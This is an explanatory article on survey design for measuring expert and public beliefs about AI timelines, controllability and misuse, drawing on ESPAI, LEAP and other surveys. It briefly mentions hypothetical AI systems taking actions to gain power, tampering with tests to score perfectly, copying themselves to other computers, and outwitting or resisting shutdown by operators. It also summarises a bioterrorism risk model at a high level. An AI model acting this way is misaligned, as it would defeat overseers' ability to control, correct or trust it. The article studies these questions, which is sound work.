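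A journalist can make experts sound excited by quoting 2047 or calm by quoting 2116. The difference can also mislead analysts who sort respondents by whether they expect powerful AI soon or late. They should compare only people who answered the same question, because otherwise many people will end up in the "late" group just because they were asked about occupations.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

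ESPAI also varied how respondents expressed their forecasts. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

A consistent person would give the same forecast in both formats. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 17 years would give it at least a 50% chance within 20. The fixed-year group's average curve was still below 50% at 20 years. Since the researchers assigned the formats at random, the format accounts for most or all of the difference.

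Grace and colleagues found the same effect in earlier rounds, but they don't explain it and don't know which format is more accurate. People given a list running to 50 years may treat it as a hint about the sensible range and spread their probability along it. Alternatively, many people may be reluctant to write a high percentage beside a near date but willing to write "15 years" beside 50%.

The researchers weighted the two formats equally to get the published figure of 24 years, or 2047. This is a reasonable compromise, but it describes neither group. Comparisons over time are more reliable when surveys use the same mixture of formats, as those in 2022 and 2023 did. Between those years, the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. That is less than the 17-year gap between formats, but even the slower group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined 37 years in 2022, so the shift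 was probably real. Comparing a fixed-year forecast from one survey with a fixed-probability forecast from another would be much less reliable.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

A question about one milestone leaves out most of what AI might do. LEAP's first round, in mid-2025, tried to cover more by describing three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues told panellists to consider what AI could do, whatever regulation or habit might prevent, and to count a capability only if a system had it reliably and for no more than a human professional's pay. Each scenario ran to several paragraphs. These are some of the main differences:

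| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a good PhD student, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Faster improvements to existing technology, with people assisting automated laboratories | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software work | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
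| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and mend the plumbing |
| Cars | No car that can drive everywhere a person can | Cars that can | Cars that can, and are far safer than human drivers |

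Critics objected that the slow scenario already contains a lot of progress. Someone who expected a long stall, or no useful household robots by 2030, had no matching scenario and would have to pick "slow", along with people who expected everything in it. The study's summary made the problem worse by describing the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's dishwasher-unloading robots, given what robots could do in 2025.

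A researcher on the project answered that panellists had to say which scenario *best matched* events, so "slow" also covers anything slower. He said more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and tired respondents give worse answers. He added that the question was never meant to capture extreme outcomes, and that other LEAP questions do. His main example was the Technological Richter Scale, on which panellists rate AI's impact by 2040 from level 5, comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. The defence of "best matched" is fair but limited, and the Richter scale is a poor substitute for a question about capability because impact on society also depends on adoption and misuse.

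Disagreement about present-day AI can also affect the answers. According to the same researcher, some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while critics found that scenario wildly ambitious for 2030. Two panellists who expect equal progress over five years will choose different scenarios if they disagree about what AI could do in 2025. The Institute tried a version with a section on current capabilities, and the researcher said such additions put an extra burden on respondents. A less burdensome fix would be to pick three or four of the listed things and ask each person whether AI can do them today. This would show whether a "slow" answer reflects low expectations or a generous view of what AI can already do.

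Bundling also makes the result harder to judge. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but AI had already surpassed that level in mathematics by late 2026. Panellists who look back in 2030 may have to weigh AI's excellent mathematics against robots that still wash dishes poorly.

### A share of panellists reported as a probability

The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chance of each scenario. But the experts had been asked to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

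The difference matters even for a careful respondent. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22.5%

Ben gives rapid progress a 25% chance, also expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and thinks nobody will choose it by mistake:

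0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0 = 22.5%

Both would report about 23%, even though Ben gives rapid progress two and a half times the probability that Ana does. The answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about other experts' judgement, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Some panellists probably did not notice that they were forecasting a vote. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Misreading was a known risk in this survey. Murphy and colleagues dropped a different question, on AI tutoring in schools, because so many people had misunderstood it.

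Readers pointed out the error, and the Institute corrected both the report and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The old version still circulates in copies and news stories, where "a 23% chance of rapid AI progress" misdescribes this forecast of panellists' choices.

The Institute's researchers also defended the design. In 2030 people may still argue about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the Institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. A panellist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. The researchers added that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. These are reasonable grounds for asking about the vote, but not for leaving out the simpler question. A survey can measure the belief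 by asking "How likely is it that progress will be rapid?" and then get a forecast it can score by asking "What share of the panel will say that it was?"

### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the threshold doesn't rise if workers improve with AI's help.

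Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This question also relies on a vote, but its outcome is yes or no, so the answer is a proper probability. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

| | AGI before 2100 | Median year, if it happens | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (median year) |
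|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 | 2028 |
| US public | – | – | 2037 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary compares the public with the other groups on the narrower software question in the last column. METR, a testing organisation, measures how long a task takes a human expert and then checks whether AI can complete it. The public's date is seven years later than the experts', but the gap for AGI may be different.

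The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, so the overall chances by those dates are about 20% and 60%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but treating 2050 as the even-odds date would overstate the chance of AGI by then by about 10 percentage points.

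The words "commercially available" make answers depend on more than beliefs about capability. If a company built a system that met the performance standard but judged it too hard to control to sell, it would not count as AGI. A respondent who expects this might give a late date for AGI while expecting the capability early, and an analyst would mistake a controllability belief for a capability belief. A footnote in the summary also describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so readers who rely on the footnote will think the experts forecast something harder than the main definition describes.

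The 2050 date for AGI is close to ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI, but this doesn't show that experts roughly agree, because HLMI includes physical work, so it should be harder to reach, and the ESPAI date came more than two years earlier. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In a survey about AI in 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to meet the HLMI definition by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and that most were early in their careers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2026 was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. The Metaculus question defines AGI by four conditions of its own, which 80,000 Hours considers a poor definition.

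### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some capability forecasts from these surveys can already be compared with events, and the most striking cases are in mathematics. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

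Two years later, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked a similar question, surveying 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it as 17 million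 lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed that the steps were valid.

A forecast of 60% by 2040 could still have been reasonable, since an event with a 60% chance can happen early. Experts who gave a probability below 30% did worse, and respondents who expected AI to need until 2050 were much too cautious about mathematics. That mistake doesn't prove that their HLMI dates are also too late, because computers can check proofs much more easily than they can check surgery or plumbing.

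The wording of a question still matters after the event. Alpöge guided the search himself, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This fits LEAP's "substantially assist" well, while a question about AI solving the problem alone would be open to dispute. LEAP also requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody has found a solution. If AI helped, a majority of five specialists must also judge AI's part original, important and unlikely to have happened without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defends the slow process behind the institute's prizes, which depends on mathematicians understanding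 a proof as well as on its being correct. The prize may therefore come years after the proof, so a designer who wants to measure capability should tie the question to the checked proof rather than the prize.

Shorter-term forecasts have a more even record. In the AI Digest survey, participants predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025 on five standard tests. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%), too high for a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%), and much too low for a test of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Participants also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. In LEAP's eighth round, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with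 80% success. Before the round closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The AI Digest results also show that beliefs about capability have more than one part. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and HLMI to come late if they think the tests are a poor measure of real work. A survey that uses test-score forecasts to measure beliefs about very capable AI would misclassify this person.

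### Why an unsplit risk figure cannot take in the news

News about capability can change two equal risk figures by different amounts, as with respondents A and B earlier, even when people agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose Carla and Dev both put the risk at 5%, with no risk unless very capable AI arrives. Carla gives its arrival a 20% chance and Dev gives it 80%. Both think that the Riemann proof was three times as likely in a world where very capable AI is on its way as in one where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds of arrival by three:

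- Carla's odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, so her probability of arrival rises from 20% to about 43%. Her total risk goes from 5% to 10.7%.
- Dev's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1, so his probability rises from 80% to about 92%. His total goes from 5% to 5.8%.

A researcher who had recorded only "5%" could not tell which revision to make. The news might also change Carla's and Dev's views on control. Carla may think that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also outwit its operators, while Dev may hope that it can help solve the alignment problem. A single figure would not show these changes either.

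The 5% median from ESPAI's broad extinction question has this problem. Respondents answered in 2023, when they thought such mathematics was decades off, and the only way to learn what they think now is to ask them again. ESPAI's question about outcomes once HLMI exists remains more useful, because news that HLMI is closer makes that situation more likely but doesn't by itself change how dangerous a respondent thinks it would be. LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe under slower and faster progress have the same advantage, because a reader can reweight them as the chance of each scenario changes.

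## Asking whether AI can be controlled

Two people who both expect HLMI by 2047 may disagree completely about whether anyone could switch it off. A survey has to ask about that directly, and the word "control" covers at least four different questions:

- Is control technically possible? With enough time and money, could anyone build a system of a given capability that people can direct, correct and stop?
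- Will developers achieve it in time? When a company first builds such a system, will it know how to control it, and will it use what it knows?
- Will AI systems have aims of their own?
- Does the respondent personally feel in control of how AI affects their life?

Suppose a survey asks people to agree or disagree that "humans can control AI". An engineer who thinks the technical problem can be solved, but expects competing companies to skip the work, could honestly give either answer. A nurse whose hospital uses a program to assign shifts may feel she has no control over AI, even though her managers can switch the program off at any time.

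An AI's aims are a separate matter from whether people can control it. A trading program can wreck a market before anyone has time to react, and people can recognize this without believing that the program wants anything. A weak system might also pursue a goal its makers never intended and still be easy to stop.

The question about developers comes closest to measuring belief about controllability, because that belief concerns what people will be able to do in practice. The question about technical possibility helps explain answers to it. Someone who thinks control is impossible at some level of capability will probably want nobody to build systems that capable, while someone who thinks it is possible but slow to achieve may only want more time and research.

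### "Sufficiently advanced" for what?

Questions about control often assume a level of capability without specifying it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that people "may no longer be able" to switch off AI once it is "sufficiently advanced".

If a respondent takes "sufficiently" to mean advanced enough to prevent a shutdown, the statement is true by definition and they should agree. A respondent who imagines a somewhat better chatbot will probably disagree, even though both may have the same view of how hard it would be to stop a much more powerful machine. The word "may" is also a problem, since a 1% chance is enough to make the statement true.

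"Superintelligence" is a little better, because it means something far beyond human ability. But one person may imagine a system that beats the best scientists, while another imagines one that could outwit all of humanity together.

The definition of HLMI gives a designer a level to state. The shutdown question could become:

> Suppose a company has built an AI system that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. No more capable system exists. The company decides to shut it down permanently. How likely is the company to succeed within a week? Please answer even if you doubt that anyone will ever build such a system.

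This version specifies who is trying to stop the system and what counts as success. Respondents give a probability, so the wording no longer needs "may". HLMI might not remain the most capable AI for long, so without the sentence about more capable systems, people who expect a quick jump in capability would be judging a different system. Grace and colleagues report that the median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI and a 60% chance after thirty years.

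The designer could ask the same question about a weaker system, such as one that can complete a month-long software project. Much lower confidence for the stronger system would suggest that the respondent's doubts depend on capability. If confidence is equally low for both, the respondent may simply distrust companies.

The question still doesn't say when HLMI is built, so someone who expects it in 2030 will imagine a company with little time to prepare, while someone who expects it in 2090 will imagine decades of safety research. Adding a year would fix this, but some respondents would then have to imagine a date they find absurd. A designer who wants to ask whether control is technically possible can remove the time pressure, for example by asking respondents to suppose that the company spent fifty years learning to control such systems before it built one.

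### What researchers expected of AI in 2043

ESPAI's 2023 round listed eleven traits and asked how likely each one was to appear in "at least some" of the leading AI systems of 2043. Between 649 and 667 researchers answered each question. Five of the traits show how differently such items bear on control:

| Trait | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely | Capability |
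| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely | Capability and control |
| Often behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% said likely or very likely | Mostly control |
| Give trustworthy explanations of their actions | Median answer "even chance" (40–60%) | Mostly control |
| Take actions to attain power | Median answer below "even chance" | Aims and control |

Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals belongs under both capability and controllability. A system that discovers a cheaper way to make a drug has this trait, and so does one that gets a perfect score by tampering with the test. An analyst who counts all 82.3% of respondents as worried about control will therefore include people who only expected AI to be capable.

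Taking actions to attain power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below "even chance". Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister. It is the closest of the five to a question about aims, but it doesn't specify whose aims. A system that gathers power on a dictator's orders would count, and a respondent thinking of that case would be expressing a belief about misuse. The trait also includes failed attempts, so someone could answer "very likely" and still expect people to stop every attempt.

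The phrase "at least some" makes all these answers harder to interpret. One power-seeking system in one laboratory would justify a worrying answer, even if every other system behaved well. On the item about explanations, one trustworthy system would justify a reassuring answer. The same person can therefore consistently say that both traits are very likely.

The year doesn't fix the level of capability either. Some respondents will have expected HLMI by then, and others only better chatbots. Comparing only people who gave the same answer about AI talking like an expert wouldn't help much, because four in five thought this trait likely or very likely, and it describes a level of capability far below HLMI.

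### Knowing why a system made a choice

Another ESPAI question asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices. The survey explained this as the AI correctly describing its internal decision-making in a way that humans can understand, even if the decision itself was incorrect. Without that clarification, some people would instead have judged whether AI makes good decisions.

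Of 912 respondents, only 20% gave this better than even odds for 2028, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning 10–40%. The median for trustworthy explanations in 2043 was higher, at "even chance". However, respondents had to consider typical systems for 2028, but only "at least some" systems for 2043. That change alone could account for the higher median, so the difference doesn't establish that researchers expected progress over those fifteen years.

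Understanding a system's reasons can help people control it, but either is possible without the other. Engineers can switch off a program without knowing why it rejected a loan application. They could also fully understand why a system was copying itself to other computers and be unable to stop it. A respondent's pessimism about explaining AI decisions is therefore only partial evidence that they doubt AI can be controlled.

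### How important and hard researchers think alignment is

ESPAI based its questions about the alignment problem on an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Respondents read a summary of his claim that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then said whether this was an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was.

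Grace and colleagues report that 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. 36% said it was "harder" than other problems in AI, and 21% said "much harder". But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The difficulty question comes close to asking whether control is technically possible, but a problem can be harder than others and still have a solution. A respondent who chose "much harder" may expect researchers to solve it well before HLMI arrives, while one who chose an easier answer may expect companies to ignore the solution.

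Beliefs about capability also affect these answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an account of the survey on the forum LessWrong, includes the start of Russell's argument, which concerns "highly advanced AI" and its ability to make high-quality decisions. People who think such AI is a century away could reasonably call the problem important and hard, but not especially valuable to work on now. People who expect it soon but doubt that current research can make any progress could give the same three answers.

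ESPAI also found that 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This can be consistent with the lukewarm answers about working on alignment, because safety research was a much broader category that included policy research and, in one version of the question, reducing bias in AI models. Respondents were also judging its priority relative to the current level, so they could want more of it without preferring it to other work in AI.

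Russell's argument shows why questions about AI having "aims of its own" need careful wording. The system he describes pursues the goal people gave it, but that goal leaves out something they care about. A respondent who accepts the argument could say that AI will never have aims of its own and still expect people to lose control of it. It would be clearer to ask whether AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend.

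### A 2021 survey that separated research from intentions

In May 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Forty-four replied, or about 38%.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". Only the cause was different:

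| Cause named in the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | about 30% | 20% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | about 40% | 30% |

A note defined "enough" by comparison with a future in which humanity made a huge effort on safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built AGI. Someone who thinks control is technically impossible should therefore give a low answer to the question about research, because even that effort would fail, and a high answer to the question about intentions.

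Respondents gave this and other reasons for a gap in their comments. One, who answered 26% and 66%, said that alignment might be impossible, that developers might apply a solution badly, or that developers who used it might lose out to competitors. Another, who answered 10% and 12%, said the difference was because developers might not do what the research recommended. A gap can reflect doubts about whether alignment is technically possible or about how developers will behave, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure either doubt on its own. A few people gave the higher figure for research. One of them, who answered 73% and 70%, was also counting dangers other than misalignment that have technical solutions.

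Neither question specified a date or a level of capability. One person answered about 2% to both, then added that they gave humanity a 94% chance of achieving AGI, so their low figures didn't come from doubts about capability. Another answered 50% to the question about intentions, partly because it seemed to include futures in which nobody builds AI advanced enough to do what people want. They gave about 15% on a narrower reading. Without that comment, a reader would have attributed the whole 50% to fear of AI that disobeys.

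Because the question used the word "intended", answers could also depend on beliefs about misuse. One respondent pointed out that the people deploying AI might have bad intentions, in which case the future could be better if the system failed to carry them out. This respondent answered 56%, but would have answered 38% if they had taken the question literally.

Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his question about research. Among the most comparable respondents, 11 of 19 (58%) did. The sample was small and AI has changed a lot since 2021, so none of these percentages is a guide to what safety researchers think now. The comments are still useful to anyone drafting a question about control, and they are a good reason to give respondents space to explain their numbers.

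### Do human-like descriptions make AI seem harder to control?

News stories often say that an AI model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that this language misleads readers about what AI is. If it also made people more afraid of losing control of AI, survey designers would have to remove it from their questions.

Hou and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026. They recruited 900 US residents with no background in computer science and randomly assigned each person one of five sets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. They analysed responses from the 815 who passed a reading test. Two sets described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. In each pair, one set used human-like language and the other gave the same content in plainer terms, for example replacing "behave in ways"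 with "exhibit patterns". The fifth set consisted of warnings about catastrophe.

Before reading, participants rated three statements about losing control on a five-point agreement scale. Afterwards, they rated three others on the same scale. They were instructed to consider only the AI's behaviour, not the intentions of its developers and operators, which helps keep misuse out of the answers.

| Articles read | People | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
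|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plainer wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about catastrophe | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Among people who read the human-like version, agreement fell by 0.12 points less for language models and 0.06 points more for recommendation systems. The average effect of human-like wording was thus about 0.03 points, which is tiny on a five-point scale.

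Hou and colleagues judged the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the data were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect on beliefs about control as if it had an effect of the size the researchers had allowed for. For language models alone, the factor was only about two, which they treat as inconclusive. They add that repeated exposure over months might have more effect than a single reading.

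Agreement fell after the reading in every group, even among people who had read warnings about catastrophe, probably because the statements changed. The earlier statements included the claims that AI can influence people's opinions and that people may come to rely on it too much, which are easy to accept without expecting any loss of control. The later ones included the statement about turning AI off. The drop is therefore poor evidence that reading about AI reassures people. The groups can still be compared fairly, because everyone saw the same statements in the same order.

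Agreement fell by about 0.37 points more among people who had read about recommendation systems than among those who had read about language models, which is a more striking result than the one about language. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.06 for this gap, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. More people failed the reading test on language models (63 of 400, compared with 19 of 400), but the remaining groups had almost the same scores before reading.

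The articles probably changed which machines people had in mind. After reading several pages about film suggestions, respondents may take "AI systems" to mean something that anyone could switch off. If so, answers to a control question that doesn't state a capability level can depend on what respondents have just read, including earlier questions in the same survey.

### Predictable consequences and controllable systems

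Some public surveys ask about predictability, which sounds close to control. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked "how predictable or unpredictable" people thought AI's consequences for society were, on a seven-point scale. They asked separately whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society", from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk").

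It was sensible to measure the severity of AI's consequences separately from their unpredictability, since a person can regard mass unemployment as both terrible and predictable. But the consequences of AI can be unpredictable even when the systems are under perfect control. Drivers could steer and stop their cars, but nobody could have foreseen everything that cars would do to cities. A high score for unpredictability may reflect doubts about how governments, employers and voters will react, so it doesn't measure whether people believe AI can be controlled.

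The survey also asked whether people expected AI to affect them personally for better or worse at work, in policing and in war. Expecting a good or bad effect is different from feeling in control, because an employee can benefit from a system that only the boss can change. To measure personal control, a survey could ask how much say people have over whether their employer uses AI to make decisions about them.

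Lundgren and Tallberg then had respondents choose between pairs of proposed AI regulations. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals to protect people's safety than proposals to promote innovation. This preference was stronger among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable and among those who considered AI a risk.

The people who find AI's consequences unpredictable could be largely the same people who see AI as risky. The researchers divided the sample by one answer at a time, so perceived risk may account for part of the apparent effect of unpredictability. To check for this confounding, an analyst could compare people who gave the same answer about risk to see whether those who find AI's consequences less predictable still prefer safety more strongly.

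## Asking who will misuse AI and with what effect

Answers about misuse depend on what respondents think of people as well as what they think of AI. Someone who expects terrorists to commit a massacre with AI's help has a view about terrorists, about the technology and about the police. A questionnaire can ask about five parts of such a belief:

- Actor: is it a lone criminal, an organised group, a company or a government?
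- Intention: do they want to cause this harm, and will they try?
- Access: can they buy, download or steal a system that is good enough?
- Added ability: how much more can they do with AI than with search engines, textbooks and hired help?
- Defences: how likely is it that the AI refuses, or that the police or anyone else stops them?

One respondent may call an attack "unlikely" because hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, and another because the police would catch nearly everyone who tried. If police budgets fall, only the second has a reason to change their answer.

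Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from one narrow route, in which an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti started with the number of people with a given level of scientific training, then estimated what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. The estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. It rises to about 1% if AI teaches another tenth of science graduates the laboratory skills and helps attackers plan.

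In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Most of the people who gain this ability have less training in biology than specialists, and Righetti expects them to try less often. The scenario also assumes that people without specialist training would try twice as often once AI had made success more likely. Added ability can therefore change intention, so a survey should ask about attempts and success under the same assumption about AI. All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%, and the median estimate from eleven reviewers was 0.6%.

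### Rewriting "bad actors will use AI to cause harm"

Suppose a survey asks whether people agree that "bad actors will use AI to cause harm". The statement doesn't specify who the bad actors are, how much AI helps them, or how serious the harm is. A bad actor could be a teenager with a deepfake app or an army. The AI might only correct the spelling in a ransom note, which would add almost nothing to the harm. The harm could be a stolen password or an epidemic. Criminals already use AI, so anyone who reads the statement literally should agree with it, even if they think AI has made crime no worse.

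Published questions often specify some parts of a misuse scenario and leave out others. Startup Daily (2025) reports two surveys by the Australian National University's National Security College, in which more than 12,000 people rated the seriousness of 15 possible threats over the next decade. In July 2025, "the use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people and businesses" ranked highest, with 77% calling it a major or moderate threat. The item specifies the target and implies an intention, but leaves out the actor and what AI adds to the attack. Another item, about a foreign country interfering in Australia's politics, economy or society, specifies a type of actor but no tool, and 72% called it a major or moderate threat. A respondent worried about foreign agents using AI could have had the same event in mind when rating both items.

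A better version asks about the parts in turn:

> These questions are about criminal or terrorist groups that do not work for any government.
>
> 1. How likely is it that at least one such group will try to kill 1,000 or more people in a single attack before the end of 2030?
> 2. If these groups could use any AI system that the public can buy or download, how many out of 1,000 such attempts would succeed?
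> 3. If they had no AI at all, how many out of 1,000 such attempts would succeed?
> 4. If they had the AI systems in question 2, but every supplier of dangerous materials had to check its customers, how many out of 1,000 such attempts would succeed?

The introduction specifies the actor, question 1 covers intention, and question 2 specifies access. The difference between the answers to questions 2 and 3 is how much the respondent thinks AI adds, and the difference between 2 and 4 is how much they think a particular defence would prevent. Most people find it easier to count attempts out of 1,000 than to choose between 0.2% and 0.5%.

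These questions still don't measure whether people think AI would lead more groups to try, as Righetti's scenario assumes. A designer who cares about this would need to ask question 1 again for a world without AI. The questions also can't be adapted to governments by changing one word, because a government doesn't need a public chatbot, and the act people fear from it is more likely to be something like using AI to find and jail peaceful critics.

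### Distrust of an actor is not an expectation of misuse

People can distrust a company without expecting it to hurt anyone on purpose. Dreksler and colleagues explain that a question about trust may measure confidence in another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Only doubts about integrity come close to a belief about misuse, and even a company that lies about its safety tests may not want to attack anyone. Their review found low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often not much more trust in governments. These findings don't measure how many people expect companies or governments to use AI as a weapon.

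In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), for example, Talbot Mills Research asked 2,010 adults to choose between two descriptions of the companies developing AI. 28% thought the companies were probably working hard on suitable guardrails, while 62% thought they were more likely to be "pursuing profits at any cost" with little regard for how their tools might be misused. In the second description, the companies are careless and somebody else does the harm, so the 62% belongs under defences and should not be reported as evidence that most Australians expect AI companies to misuse AI.

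In the same survey, 27% said technology companies and AI providers should be most responsible for managing AI's risks, second only to government at 38%. Respondents might choose the companies because they trust them, or because they think whoever makes a dangerous product should deal with it.

Questions about who should decide are also hard to interpret. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of Americans by Bryson Gillette, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop very capable AI. They may suspect the companies' motives, or they may think scientists know more. Respondents who knew least about what AI can already do ranked the companies first.

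Distrust also has different consequences depending on its target. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative 2023 US survey that measured trust in government, AI companies and AI technology separately. People who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing or banning some AI development, while people who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to. Averaging the answers into a single trust score would partly cancel out these opposite relationships. Someone afraid of government surveillance might also oppose government regulation, and a reader could easily mistake that opposition for a lack of worry about AI.

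A survey designer can avoid this by asking two questions about the same actor. For a government, one might be "How competent is the government at regulating AI companies?" and the other "How likely is it that the government will use AI to punish people for lawful political activity before 2031?"

### What AI researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey behind the UCL article "our survey suggests not". The survey asked researchers about their worries both with a fixed list and in their own words. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started the questionnaire and 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

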